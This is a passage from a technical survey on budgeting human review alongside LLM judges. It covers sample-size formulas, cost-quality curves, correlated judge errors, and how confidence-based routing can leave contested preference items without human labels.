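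Sargent and colleagues proved a related limit on reducing human review over time. If people's preferences are noisy and the chance of a human comparison between two models shrinks toward zero, no well-behaved estimate of that pair's win rate can keep improving at the usual rate, where quadrupling the data halves the error, though it can still improve more slowly. A judge that predicted every human label would remove the need for human review, but no real judge can do that when people's own labels vary.

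A good judge can still reduce other costs. In a simulation with four models at very different prices, Sargent and colleagues used the judge's labels to make up for comparing the expensive models less often. With the same number of human labels and about the same precision, this cut the cost of running the models by 53% when the judge had access to the true preference probabilities, 14% when it was halfway between that and useless, and 0.2% when it was useless.

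### How many human reviews to buy

The formulas from Angelopoulos and colleagues start from prices. Often a developer starts instead from the precision they need and wants to know how many human reviews it will take. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, provides a formula for this. Let n* be the number of human labels that would give enough precision without a judge, N the total number of items the judge labels, and R² the estimated squared correlation between human and judge labels. The required number of human reviews is approximately

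n = N × (1 − R²)/(N/n* − R²).

With n* = 200, R² = 0.7 and N = 2,000, the required n is 65. With only 400 judge labels, it is 93. n can't fall below n* × (1 − R²), which is 60 here, however large N becomes. This is another form of the limit from Dorner and colleagues.

An R² of 0.7 is optimistic for preference queries. With evenly matched models and balanced errors, it requires the judge to agree with people on about 92% of items. At 80% agreement, R² is 0.36 and the developer needs 133 reviews instead of 65.

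A target of 200 labels is also modest, since the margin of error on a win rate is then about 7 points. For a margin of 3 points, n* is 1,067. With 10,000 judge labels and 80% agreement, the developer needs 710 human reviews. At $1.30 per human label and one cent per judge label, the judge labels cost $100 and save about $464 in human labels.

Kim also considers review rates that differ between types of item. Suppose a developer has 500 items with an R² of 0.8 and 500 with an R² of 0.3, and n* is again 200. The fewest reviews that suffice are 33 of the first type and 61 of the second, or 94 in total, while a uniform rate would take about 101. The split follows the same square-root rule as active sampling. In Kim's comparisons, separate rates saved up to 12.9% of the reviews when the judge was very good on one type and very poor on the other, but barely more than 2% when the gap was moderate.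 A bad split can be much worse than a uniform rate. Reviewing 150 of the first type and 45 of the second, or 195 in total, gives no more precision than the plan with 94.

The formula depends on an R² that usually comes from a small pilot study. If a developer plans for 0.7 and buys 65 reviews, but the true value is 0.5, the result is as precise as one from 126 human labels instead of the planned 200. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low R². The formula also assumes that human ratings are a reliable standard, and Kim leaves inconsistent raters to future work.

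Choosing the pilot items carefully may give a better estimate of the judge's reliability. The method in *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) draws 20 random sets of items and correlates the judge's scores on each set with those of other AI models. It then sends human annotators the set whose correlation is closest to that of the whole dataset. Compared with using a single random set, this reduced the average error in the estimated reliability by 18.7% and required 32.5% fewer human labels for the same accuracy. On one medical dataset, it saved about $1,042 in expert time.

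This approach makes the estimate less noisy but no longer guarantees that it is right on average, which can be a good trade when the budget covers only a few dozen labels. It works only if the judge's agreement with other AI models varies across sets of items in the same way as its agreement with people. AI models often share mistakes, so a set that is typical by their judgments could still contain too few of the items on which people disagree with all of them.

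## Drawing and reading cost-quality curves

A cost-quality curve plots the quality of a set of labels, or of a model trained on them, against the money spent on labeling. Developers can use it to compare routers and to decide how many human labels to buy.

### Building the curve

The developer starts with a sample of items that each have a judge label, a human label and a reference answer. The first point on the curve is the accuracy and cost of the judge's labels alone. The developer then ranks the items by router score, starting with those the router would escalate first, and replaces the judge's labels with human ones a batch at a time. The accuracy and total cost after each batch give another point.

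The curve needs four baselines:

- Judge only, where nobody reviews anything.
- Human only, where people label every item and the developer doesn't run the judge.
- Random mixing, where the developer spends as much on people as the router does but picks their items by chance. Its accuracy lies on a straight line between the judge's and the human accuracy.
- The oracle router, which marks the highest accuracy that any choice between the two labels could reach.

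Most of these points come from the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues. The costs below assume 5.5 human ratings per sentence at the earlier estimate of 68 cents each, and one cent for each of the AI's 50 checks per sentence.

| Policy | Sent to people | Accuracy | Judge cost | Human cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge only | 0% | 87.7% | $959 | – | $959 |
| Random mixing | 14.6% | 86.7% | $959 | $1,047 | $2,006 |
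| Confidence routing | 14.6% | 89.3% | $959 | $1,047 | $2,006 |
| Human only | 100% | 80.6% | – | $7,173 | $7,173 |

Random mixing gives 87.7 − 0.146 × (87.7 − 80.6), or about 86.7%. Routing is 2.6 points better than random mixing at the same cost, but only 1.6 points better than the judge alone. The gain over random mixing measures how well the router chose its sentences, but the gain over the judge is the one that matters for deciding whether to buy human labels at all.

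The study doesn't report an oracle, but the safety study by Shi and colleagues has the figures needed to calculate one. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and unassisted raters, the oracle's accuracy would rise from 65.3% to 78.0% as the first 12.7% of items went to people, because each of those human labels would correct a mistake by Sonnet. Accuracy would then stay flat over the items that both sources get right or both get wrong. Sending people the last 15.5% of items, which only Sonnet gets right, would lower accuracy to 62.5%.

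### Why the curve can peak and fall

A curve rises as long as people are more accurate than the judge on the next batch, and falls once they are less accurate. In the fact-checking study, people did better than the AI on the 280 least certain sentences but were 10.2 points less accurate on the other 1,638. Sending those 1,638 to people too would lower overall accuracy from 89.3% to 80.6%.

The gain disappears long before that. Routing beat the AI judge alone only at thresholds below 0.74, and 611 sentences, or 32%, had a confidence of 0.75 or less. So the curve drops back to the judge-only level before a third of the sentences are sent to people. A developer who could afford $7,173 of human ratings would get better labels by spending only $2,006.

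### Costs that curves often leave out

Many curves have the share of items sent to people on the horizontal axis instead of dollars. This leaves out the cost of the 5.5 human ratings per sentence and of the AI's 50 samples. In the table, those samples cost almost as much as the human ratings.

Escalated items can also take longer to label. The 68-cent price comes from the first round of the fact-checking study, which covered all the sentences. In the next round, raters saw only the 611 less certain sentences, most of them with AI output to read, and they slowed from 25.2 ratings an hour to 14.2. At that pace a rating costs $1.21, and the bill for the 280 escalated sentences rises from $1,047 to about $1,860.

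Developers may have to pay for quality checks too. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) considers annotators who have AI help and may accept its answers without checking them. It proposes planting tasks on which the AI is deliberately wrong and tying pay to how well annotators do on them. If one task in ten is a planted check, a $1.30 label effectively costs $1.44.

Calibration labels also cost money. Labeling 500 calibration items with 5.5 ratings each would cost $1,870, more than the human ratings for the items that the router sent to annotators. Spread over 100,000 items, this is only about two cents each, but the developer may have to pay it again after replacing the judge or retraining the router. A fair comparison pays for these labels from the same budget. Lin and colleagues did this when they compared ACT, which needs no training, with a method that trains an error detector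 on human labels.

Their cost estimates show how much a second model can add. Labeling 50,000 photographs by hand would cost $4,000, at 8 cents each. ACT would cost $600 with GPT-4o as both judge and critic, including $400 for people to review 10% of the labels. With a rented open model as the critic, the total rises to $2,500, because renting eight graphics processors for six days would cost about $2,000. That money would buy human labels for another 25,000 photographs, half of the dataset.

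Setup costs matter most for small datasets. *A Hybrid Framework for Song Lyric Annotation Based on Human-LLM Alignment* (2026) estimates that experts need 20 to 25 hours to write prompts, check results and settle disputed labels. A person can annotate 120 lines of lyrics an hour, and the scheme leaves about 74% of lines to AI. If experts and annotators earn the same wage, the scheme starts to save money at roughly 3,200 to 4,100 lines.

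Routing can also change how accurately people label, which a curve drawn from existing labels can't show. In *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026), 226 participants each classified 150 galaxy images that a router had escalated. Those who saw mostly one type were less accurate on that type than those who saw a balanced mix, possibly because they began to doubt a long run of identical answers. Routers can easily create such runs. On chest X-rays, where 3.2% of the training images showed a collapsed lung, three routers that escalated 10% of all images sent people 38–48% of the images that showed one.

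With preference queries, the developer can shuffle the outputs so that A and B are right equally often. Annotators could still notice that, say, the shorter output keeps winning, so it seems wise to check the curve with a small live trial in which annotators see the items the router escalates.

### How prices and better judges move the best point

Suppose a developer has 10,000 items in five equal groups, ordered by the judge's confidence. The developer sends whole groups to people, starting with the lowest-confidence group, and could also replace the current judge with a better one. "Total" is the accuracy of the whole dataset once people have labeled a group and all those above it.

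| Confidence | People right | Current judge right | Total | Better judge right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Nothing sent) | – | – | 80.0% | – | 88.0% |
| Lowest | 75% | 55% | 84.0% | 70% | 89.0% |
| Low | 80% | 70% | 86.0% | 84% | 88.2% |
| Middle | 84% | 85% | 85.8% | 92% | 86.6% |
| High | 87% | 93% | 84.6% | 96% | 84.8% |
| Highest | 89% | 97% | 83.0% | 98% | 83.0% |

With the current judge, accuracy peaks when people label 40% of the items. With the better judge, it peaks at 20%, and the human labels add one point of accuracy instead of six.

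Another useful point is where the curve first reaches the accuracy of the better source alone. Rao and Callison-Burch report this point for their cascades of AI judges. Here, people alone score 83%, and combining them with the current judge matches that once people label 15% of the items. At $1.30 per human label and one cent per judge label, this costs $2,050, compared with $13,000 for human labels alone.

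The most accurate point on the curve isn't necessarily the best one to buy. Suppose λ in the rule for one item is 0.1 correct labels per dollar. A human label is then worth buying only if people are more accurate than the judge by over 2.7 percentage points when the label costs 27 cents, 13 points when it costs $1.30, and 50 points when it costs $5, the price Saha and colleagues use as an example.

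| Price of a human label | Cost ratio with a one-cent judge | Best human share, current judge | Best human share, better judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.27 | 0.037 | 40% | 20% |
| $1.30 | 0.008 | 20% | 0% |
| $5.00 | 0.002 | 0% | 0% |

When the budget is fixed, the judge's price determines how much is left for human labels. With $2,700 and the current judge at one cent, the developer can buy 2,000 human labels and reach 84% accuracy. If the better judge costs 13 cents, the developer can buy only 1,076 human labels but reaches 88.5%. Even at 27 cents, which would use up the whole budget, the better judge would score 88% by itself, which is more than the current judge can reach with any number of human labels.

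When the labels are for training, the developer can also spend spare money on labeling more items. Hakimi and colleagues compared 530 human labels, chosen in rounds to be informative and costing $44, with about 25,000 AI labels costing $29. On three of four base models, the classifier trained on AI labels scored 0.048 to 0.068 higher on F1, and on the fourth the two were about equal. A curve that holds the number of items fixed leaves out this option.

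### ACT's budget experiments

In ACT, people review the labels that a critic rates most likely to be wrong. Lin and colleagues call the judge's error rate the "ideal" human budget, because people must review at least that share of the labels to fix every mistake. The ideal budget was 11.5% for one dataset of photographs labeled by GPT-4o and 33.8% for irony in tweets.

Real critics miss many of the mistakes at this budget, as the earlier results for tweets and medical scans showed. Across the datasets, quality generally rose quickly at first and then leveled off. On most datasets, the last mistakes disappeared only when people reviewed everything.

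Lin and colleagues then trained models on the labels. Those trained on GPT-4o's labels alone were 2.9 to 10.2 points less accurate than those trained on human labels. With the ideal budget and a modified training loss, the gap was 0.1 to 3.3 points. Adding a 10% buffer to the ideal budget nearly closed this gap on four of the six datasets and greatly reduced it on the other two. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the judge's error rate first and adding a reasonable buffer. If the 10% is a share of the dataset, the buffer would nearly double the human budget for the photographs, from 11.5% to 21.5%.

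Some of the improvement came from the training loss. One version of the loss gives unreviewed labels less weight. On the medical scans, a model trained on the same mixed labels reached 67.0% accuracy with this version and 61.8% with the ordinary loss, compared with 67.8% for all human labels. The test set had only 262 questions, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, a curve for trained models depends on the training method as well as the router.

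Lin and colleagues compare critics by the area under the curve, which is the share of mistakes fixed, averaged over every budget from 0% to 100%. Random review scores 50%. For GPT-4o's labels on pictures of cars, a perfect critic would score about 95%, and the six critics tested scored between 53% and 71%. *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences* (2025) uses a similar area and reports how much each router improves on a random one.

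The area gives a 90% budget as much weight as a 10% budget, so a developer who plans to review a tenth of the items should compare the curves at 10% instead. Large differences in area can also have little effect on the final model. Training with the best of the six critics gave 86.2% accuracy on the car pictures, and training with the worst gave 85.2%.

### Spending on several judges before paying a person

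A developer can often improve the labels by making more judge calls before paying human annotators. Saha and colleagues' method gives more calls to items whose scores vary more, and it reached the same worst-case error as the closest practical alternatives with almost half as many calls.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*, extended this approach to judges with different prices. If a call costs c and the scores have variance σ², then spending b on one item buys b/c calls, and their average has variance

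c × σ²/b.

The best judge for an item is therefore the one with the lowest c × σ². Suppose a one-cent judge has a variance of 1 on a difficult item, and a ten-cent judge has a variance of 0.05. A dollar buys 100 calls to the first, whose average has a variance of 0.01, or 10 calls to the second, whose average has a variance of 0.005, so the expensive judge is the better buy. On an easy item where the variances are 0.02 and 0.01, the cheap judge is five times as efficient. The variances are unknown at first, so the method calls every judge a few times on each item before spending the rest of the budget.

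The rule assumes that every judge is right on average, so it can favor a judge that is consistent but biased. In a test with three judges on HelpSteer2, a set of rated AI answers, the error stopped falling before it reached zero. Lee and colleagues suggest this happened because the judges' average scores differed from the reference scores, a gap that more calls can't correct. All three judges had the same price, so the test doesn't show how well the method handles real price differences.

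Zhu and colleagues' method calls some judges only on certain types of item. They also use their labeled sample to find "copies", which add nothing to the judges already chosen, and "complements", which are worth calling on every item. They stop adding judges when the reduction in error from adding another, minus a charge for its price, falls below a threshold.

On Chatbot Arena comparisons, the procedure stopped after one judge. Simply calling all seven raised the mean squared error from 0.232 to 0.246, and the best way of combining them lowered it only to 0.229. On difficult math problems, calling all five judges reduced the error from 0.073 to 0.054. Extra judges seem more useful for items with a right answer than for ordinary preferences.

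The best judge can also depend on the size of the budget. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) presents a method that divides a budget among several sources to estimate an average. As the budget grows, the method shifts from cheap judges to more accurate, expensive ones. This makes sense because extra calls to a weak judge eventually stop helping.

*Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) minimizes the combined cost of data, AI scores and human labels while limiting the chance of a wrong conclusion. It values a human label only for information missing from the AI score, so the label is less valuable when an accurate judge has scored the same item.

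*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses two thresholds on an uncertainty score. A fast model labels the items below the first threshold, a slower reasoning model labels those between the two, and people label the rest. To choose the thresholds, the developer buys human labels for a random share of the calibration items, computes an upper bound on the error rate for each pair of thresholds, and picks the cheapest pair whose bound is within the error limit.

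Spending less on calibration can make routing more expensive later. Suppose there are 1,000 calibration items, the error limit is 5%, and a pair of thresholds has an observed error rate of 3%. With human labels on half of the items, the 95% upper bound is about 4.3%, so the pair passes. With labels on only a tenth of them, the bound is about 5.8%, so the developer has to use stricter thresholds and send more of the later items to the reasoning model or to people.

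On a set of math problems, HyPAC cost 78.5% less than having people label everything and kept the error rate below 5%. The test used the benchmark's own answers as the human labels, so human error was zero by definition.

### When the purchased labels are also the answer key

Many experiments measure accuracy against the same human labels that the router buys. Every purchased label then counts as correct, so sending every item to people always scores 100%, and the curve can't fall as the router buys more labels. Zeng and colleagues prove that sending more items to people never increases the error rate, but they assume that human labels are correct. Lin and colleagues make the same assumption when they measure label accuracy.

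The fact-checking study shows how misleading this can be. If Jain and colleagues had used the crowdworkers' majority verdict as the reference instead of the trained fact-checkers' verdict, the AI would have matched this reference on about 73% of the sentences, assuming the AI and the crowd made independent mistakes.

| Sentences sent to people | Accuracy against fact-checkers | Accuracy against the crowd itself |
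|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 73% |
| 14.6%, at random | 86.7% | 77% |
| All | 80.6% | 100% |

A developer who relied on the second column of results would conclude that every sentence should go to the crowd, which is the least accurate policy in the first column. Random routing would also look useful, even though it does harm.

The developer can avoid this by scoring the curve with labels the router can't buy, such as experts' verdicts or votes from other people. If those people come from the same pool as the annotators, the curve will still favor human labels somewhat, because mistakes both groups share will count as correct.

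## How routing can take contested cases away from humans

A router can raise a dataset's measured accuracy while sending most of the questions on which people disagree to the AI judge. This can happen even when nobody intends it and all of the router's estimates are accurate.

Hard items lose human review for different reasons than contested ones. A hard item has a right answer, so keeping the judge's label is a mistake when the judge missed that answer and a person would have found it. This happens when the judge is confidently wrong, or when the developer tests the judge against hurried crowdworkers and concludes that human review adds nothing, even though a specialist's review would have helped.

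### What people disagree about

Hard and contested items look alike in the data because annotators disagree on both. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual votes behind two public preference datasets to find out why annotators disagree. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair of outputs. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each output from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a pair as disputed if annotators preferred different outputs and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were disputed.

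They then sorted a sample of disputed pairs by cause. A pair can have more than one.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
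| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Errors in an output | 14% | 24% |

Only the last row clearly describes hard items, where an annotator may have missed a mistake. The shares are approximate because the researchers agreed only moderately when they sorted the same pairs (a kappa of just under 0.6). Still, most of the disagreement seems to come from differences in what people want, so more careful annotators wouldn't remove it.

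*JudgeProfile* (2026) offers a way to tell contested items from hard ones. Its raters agreed on 1,003 of 1,087 comparisons of specific attributes (92%), but on only 246 of 396 comparisons of which output was better overall (62%). They noticed the same differences but weighed them differently, which is typical of a contested item. On a hard item, we would expect them to disagree about the attributes too, such as which answer is more accurate.

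### Aiming for the majority's answer

Suppose a share p of people prefers output A, and the developer counts the majority's choice as right. A randomly chosen annotator is then right with probability p. If 95% of people prefer A, the judge has to be right more than 95% of the time to beat the annotator, but if 55% prefer A, 56% is enough. A router that estimates both probabilities perfectly will therefore send people the most contested items last, as in the 1,000-item example, where the best router sent none of them to humans.

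Scoring labels against a random person instead of the majority doesn't change this, because a judge that always sides with the majority matches a random person more often than another random person does. On an evenly split item, any label scores 50%.

The loss appears only when we add up the labels. In disputed pairs where one output complied with a request and the other refused, Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge preferred the complying output 68% of the time and the refusal 18%, and called the rest ties. Suppose people are evenly divided on 200 such pairs. One human vote per pair would give each side about 100 votes. A judge that had to pick a winner and kept the same ratio would choose the complying output in 158 pairs. Neither set of labels is more accurate on individual pairs, but a model trained on the judge's labels will learn to comply.

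The judge also favored some ways of refusing over others. Refusals that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of their comparisons, while those that clearly stated an inability to comply won 22%. For unclear prompts, answers that covered several readings averaged 8.48 out of 10, while those that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. Developers could reasonably choose either approach, but here the judge's labels would determine the choice.

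Training on the judge's labels also widens the gap between a reward model's scores for contested pairs. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) explains that ordinary training turns disagreement into a smaller gap between the scores of two outputs. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if people choose one kind of output over another 60% of the time, training on their labels produces a gap of 0.41 points, but if the judge chooses it 95% of the time, the gap is 2.9 points. The smaller gap is the only sign of disagreement in the scores, and sending these pairs to the judge removes it.

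Whose majority the judge follows also matters. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared three judges with the crowdworkers and the experts who labeled MultiPref, using only pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict in both answer orders. All three judges agreed with the crowdworkers' majority more often than with the experts', by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. So where the two groups differ, leaving a pair to the judge tends to favor the crowdworkers' choice. The gap was smallest for the judge that was least sensitive to answer order, so it may shrink as judges improve.

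### Confident verdicts on disputed pairs

A confidence router would still send contested items to people if the judge were unsure about them. Zhang and colleagues tested for this uncertainty with a judge that could declare a tie. The table shows how often the judge picked a winner.

| Human annotators | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly called it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
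| Disagreed | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Disagreed, with strong preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge was as decisive about the most disputed pairs as about those on which people agreed. Small gaps between reward model scores didn't identify disputed pairs either. Across eight reward models, using a small gap as the sign of a dispute gave AUROCs of 0.40 to 0.49, where random choice would give 0.5. A router using the gap would therefore send people slightly fewer disputed pairs than random choice would. Models that Zhang and colleagues trained to predict the spread of opinion reached AUROCs of 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2.

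Later studies point the same way, though they measure different things. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that the ratings of language models, reward models and AI judges matched human ratings much less closely when annotators disagreed with each other. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), an AI judge and human annotators decided which of two stories was more like a third. The judge gave its highest confidence rating on most items. On those items, it agreed with people 95–97% of the time when they were confident, but only 67% of the time in the rarer cases when they were unsure. A router that used only the judge's confidence rating would have accepted its verdicts in both cases.

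Some of a judge's "confident errors" may be disputes among human raters. Rao and Callison-Burch examined the 72 most confident errors of JEV, the cheap commercial judge, on datasets with several raters per item, and 62 were on items where the raters had split. The significance of that number depends on how common split items were overall, but it shows that not all confident errors in such a test are failures to find a right answer.

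For hard items, confident errors are simply missed corrections, as with the unsafe robot tasks in the safety study by Shi and colleagues.

### Why judges that share errors look unanimous

A developer might ask several AI judges and send the items they disagree on to human annotators. This works only if the judges make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people labeled each item. In the main task, the annotator reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The reference label is the majority's choice.

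All nine AI judges agreed with each other on 319 of 1,000 items, but they disagreed with the human majority on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02%. A router that sent humans only the items on which the judges disagreed would have missed all of these cases. Disagreement among the judges also correlated only weakly with disagreement among humans (0.30).

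Kohli summarizes the overlap as an effective number of votes,

k/(1 + (k − 1) × φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.2 votes. On RewardBench, which consists of preference pairs, it gives 2.0. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

More accurate judges can share more of their mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three judges together were equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes. The correlation was 0.20 for five small open models giving pairwise verdicts.

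Suppose two AI judges are each wrong on 8% of pairs. If their errors were independent, the second judge would disagree with 92% of the first judge's errors, and a router could send those pairs to human annotators. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, the judges are both wrong on the same 4.8% of pairs, so the second judge exposes only about 40% of the first one's errors.

### How many people 32 judges can replace

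Effective votes measure errors against a single right answer. For contested items, a better test is whether a panel of judges reproduces the spread of human answers. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) ran this test on three sets of ChaosNLI items with 32 judges, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

For each item, they compared the share of judges giving each answer with the share of people giving it. Suppose people split 60/30/10 among three answers and the judges split 90/10/0. The squared error is 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.14. If we instead estimated the human shares from m randomly drawn human labels, the expected squared error would be

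(1 − 0.6² − 0.3² − 0.1²)/m = 0.54/m.

The two errors are equal when m is 0.54/0.14, or about 3.9, so on this item the panel is worth about 3.9 human labels. For a whole dataset, the researchers average the numerators and the denominators separately across items, then divide.

| Task | 32 judges are worth | Limit with unlimited similar judges |
|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 2.3 labels | 2.4 labels |
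| Does one sentence follow from another? (SNLI) | 3.8 labels | 4.0 labels |
| Which explanation fits two observations better? | 3.4 labels | 3.7 labels |

Adding judges hardly helps because averaging reduces only part of the panel's error. Averaging over m judges divides the part that varies from judge to judge by m, but leaves the part common to the whole panel unchanged. With 32 judges, the common part already accounts for 94–96% of the error. Doubling the panel to 64 would add between 0.04 and 0.12 of a human label.

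This is worst for contested items, as a simple case shows. Suppose there are two possible answers, a share p of people gives the more common one, and every judge gives it too. A panel of any size is then worth p/(1 − p) human labels. That is nine labels when people split 90/10, 1.5 at 60/40, and one at 50/50.

The panel may be better than two to four people at finding the majority's answer, which is an easier task than the one these figures measure. The researchers chose items evenly from low, medium and high levels of human disagreement, and a dataset with fewer disputes could give higher figures. On a separate set of online comments that people had rated for toxicity, a different panel of 32 judges was worth only 1.5 labels.

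The choice of judges mattered more than their number. A panel of the five most accurate judges, with at most two replaced by less accurate but less similar ones, was worth about 2.5 labels on the MNLI items, more than all 32 judges together. However, the researchers chose and tested this panel on the same items.

### Filters that treat disagreement as noise

Developers often clean a dataset after labeling it, which can remove contested items. Zhang and colleagues note that the original public release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, so the data showed more agreement than there was among the annotators. RLTHF goes further and reverses labels that a reward model strongly contradicts, without asking a person to check them.

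Hossain and colleagues describe another common filter, which keeps a pair only if enough judges agree on it. It drops a contested pair when the judges split and keeps it when they share a preference, which makes the label look especially reliable. No person sees the pair in either case. The filter also drops hard items that divide the judges and keeps, with the wrong label, those that nearly all the judges get wrong.

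Developers have a reason to take contested cases away from humans, since the Skywork team found that reward models can learn irrelevant features from opposing preferences. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from benchmarks that an AI judge grades, because the judge penalizes models for defensible choices such as asking for clarification. Removing them makes the benchmark fairer, but the developer then needs another way to find out what users want on those prompts.

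### The price of seeing a disagreement

A single human label can't show that an item is contested, and even three labels often don't. If people split 70/30 on an item, three annotators will all agree 37% of the time, and the item will look settled.

Estimating how people split on a contested item to within 20 percentage points takes about 24 votes when they are evenly divided, which costs $31 at $1.30 a vote. The same money would buy single labels on 24 hard items. If people are 15 points more accurate than the judge on those items, the developer gains 3.6 correct labels, compared with none from the contested item, so a router that maximizes correct labels per dollar will always choose the hard items.

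### Groups whose items the judge gets confidently wrong

Confidence routing can also be uneven across groups of people or types of content. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) examines five image and text datasets on which classifiers were known to rely on misleading cues. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to look for the tube. It then misses patients with fluid but no tube, who are the most likely to need a diagnosis.

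As the researchers raised the confidence threshold, average accuracy on the accepted items improved on all five datasets, but the group with the lowest initial accuracy gained less or lost accuracy. When a classifier for pairs of sentences abstained on half of all items, accuracy rose from 77% to 95% in the second-worst group but only from 65% to 75% in the worst. On photographs of celebrities, the worst group's accuracy fell as the threshold rose, because the classifier was more often wrong on that group when it was confident.

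In a simple model of how this happens, each AI verdict has a margin equal to its confidence if it is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. The margins in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 for group A, 0.25 for group B and −0.25 for group C. The router accepts verdicts with a confidence of at least 1 and sends the remaining cases to human annotators, who are right 85% of the time.

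| Group | Judge right on all items | Items accepted | Judge right on accepted items | All labels right after routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 52% | 96% | 91% |
| B | 60% | 33% | 68% | 79% |
| C | 40% | 33% | 32% | 67% |

Among accepted labels, the gap between groups A and C grows from 44 points to 64. Jones and colleagues measured this effect. But in the complete mixed dataset, the gap shrinks to about half its original size, because people label most of group C's items. Confidence routing can therefore help the worst group overall in a hybrid scheme. However, about 70% of group C's remaining errors are now confident verdicts that the router will never send to a person.

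Jones and colleagues tested ordinary classifiers rather than AI judges, but a judge that prefers longer answers is relying on a misleading cue of the same kind. The cascade from JEV to GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar problem on JudgeBench. When Jones and colleagues trained classifiers to be about equally accurate across groups before any abstention, a stricter threshold raised accuracy in every group.

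### No labels, no correction

Saketos and colleagues point out that once a router leaves a type of query to the AI judge, it stops collecting the human labels that could show this was a mistake. Contested items are especially vulnerable to this problem because the judge can seem to perform well on them by chance alone.

Suppose a developer buys five human labels for each type of query, and stops buying them for any type on which the judge matches at least four. On a type that splits people evenly, the judge will pass this test 19% of the time. If there are 100 such types, about 19 will go to the judge permanently. If the judge instead looks worse than it is, the developer keeps buying human labels, which eventually correct the mistake. The errors that accumulate are therefore the ones that take queries away from people.

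Retraining can hide the problem further. A reward model trained on the judge's labels will tend to agree with the judge, and the developer may take this agreement as confirmation that the labels are correct.

### Evidence that doubt does find some disputes

Other results are more favorable to confidence routing. Jung and colleagues found that people disagreed more on the items the judges abstained on than on those the judges accepted. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) let models answer "hard to say". Most models differed from people most often by choosing this option when an annotator took a side. Models also hesitated on the same dimensions of legal reasoning as annotators did.

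In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) took 1,000 comments that people had rated for hate speech and measured how well several signals find the quarter that the raters disagreed on most.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| One judge's stated confidence | 0.61 |
| Agreement among ten answers from one judge | 0.64 |
| Split votes among five judges with different instructions | 0.66 |
| Votes and similarity of explanations | 0.72 |

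The last row is the paper's own method. Five copies of GPT-5.4 Nano each judge the comment from a different perspective, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression, and explain their verdicts. The method then checks whether the explanations are similar. Human disagreement was highest on comments where the copies gave similar explanations but reached different verdicts. The method lost its advantage when all five copies had the same instructions, so the different perspectives seem essential.

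All of these signals beat chance, but none is strong. If the scores are normally distributed and the router escalates 20% of items, people see about 29% of the most disputed items at an AUROC of 0.61, versus 20% under random choice. An AUROC of 0.72 raises this to 39%. Most of the disputed items still stay with the judge, and those that reach a person will usually get just one vote.

These results may differ from those of Zhang and colleagues because the tasks differ. Whether a comment is hateful is a familiar controversy that a model can recognize from the text, but the text gives fewer signs that people will disagree about how long an answer should be.

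### When it is right to spend the money elsewhere

Leaving contested items to the judge is sometimes the right choice. If a developer needs exactly one label per item and values only agreement with the majority, human votes on evenly split items are wasted, and the budget is better spent on hard items. Li, Yu and Li also cite a result by Dorner and Hardt that, for comparing two classifiers, labeling more items is better than relabeling the same ones if the budget is large enough and certain assumptions hold.

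This argument is sound for the stated goal, but it assumes that the judge's choices on contested items do no harm in aggregate. That assumption fails if the judge takes the same side in every dispute about refusals. In that case, even a single human vote per item would help by restoring the balance across items.

Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, makes a more careful case for spending elsewhere. A judge may be uncertain about the next human label for two reasons:

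total uncertainty = disagreement among people + the judge's ignorance of how people are split.

More labels reduce only the uncertainty that comes from the judge's lack of information. Lail therefore recommends escalating items with this kind of uncertainty, not those on which people are known to disagree.

This doesn't put all contested items last. In Lail's model, the judge's prediction counts as a certain number of human labels, about five on ChaosNLI. One more label reduces the expected squared error of the estimated shares by

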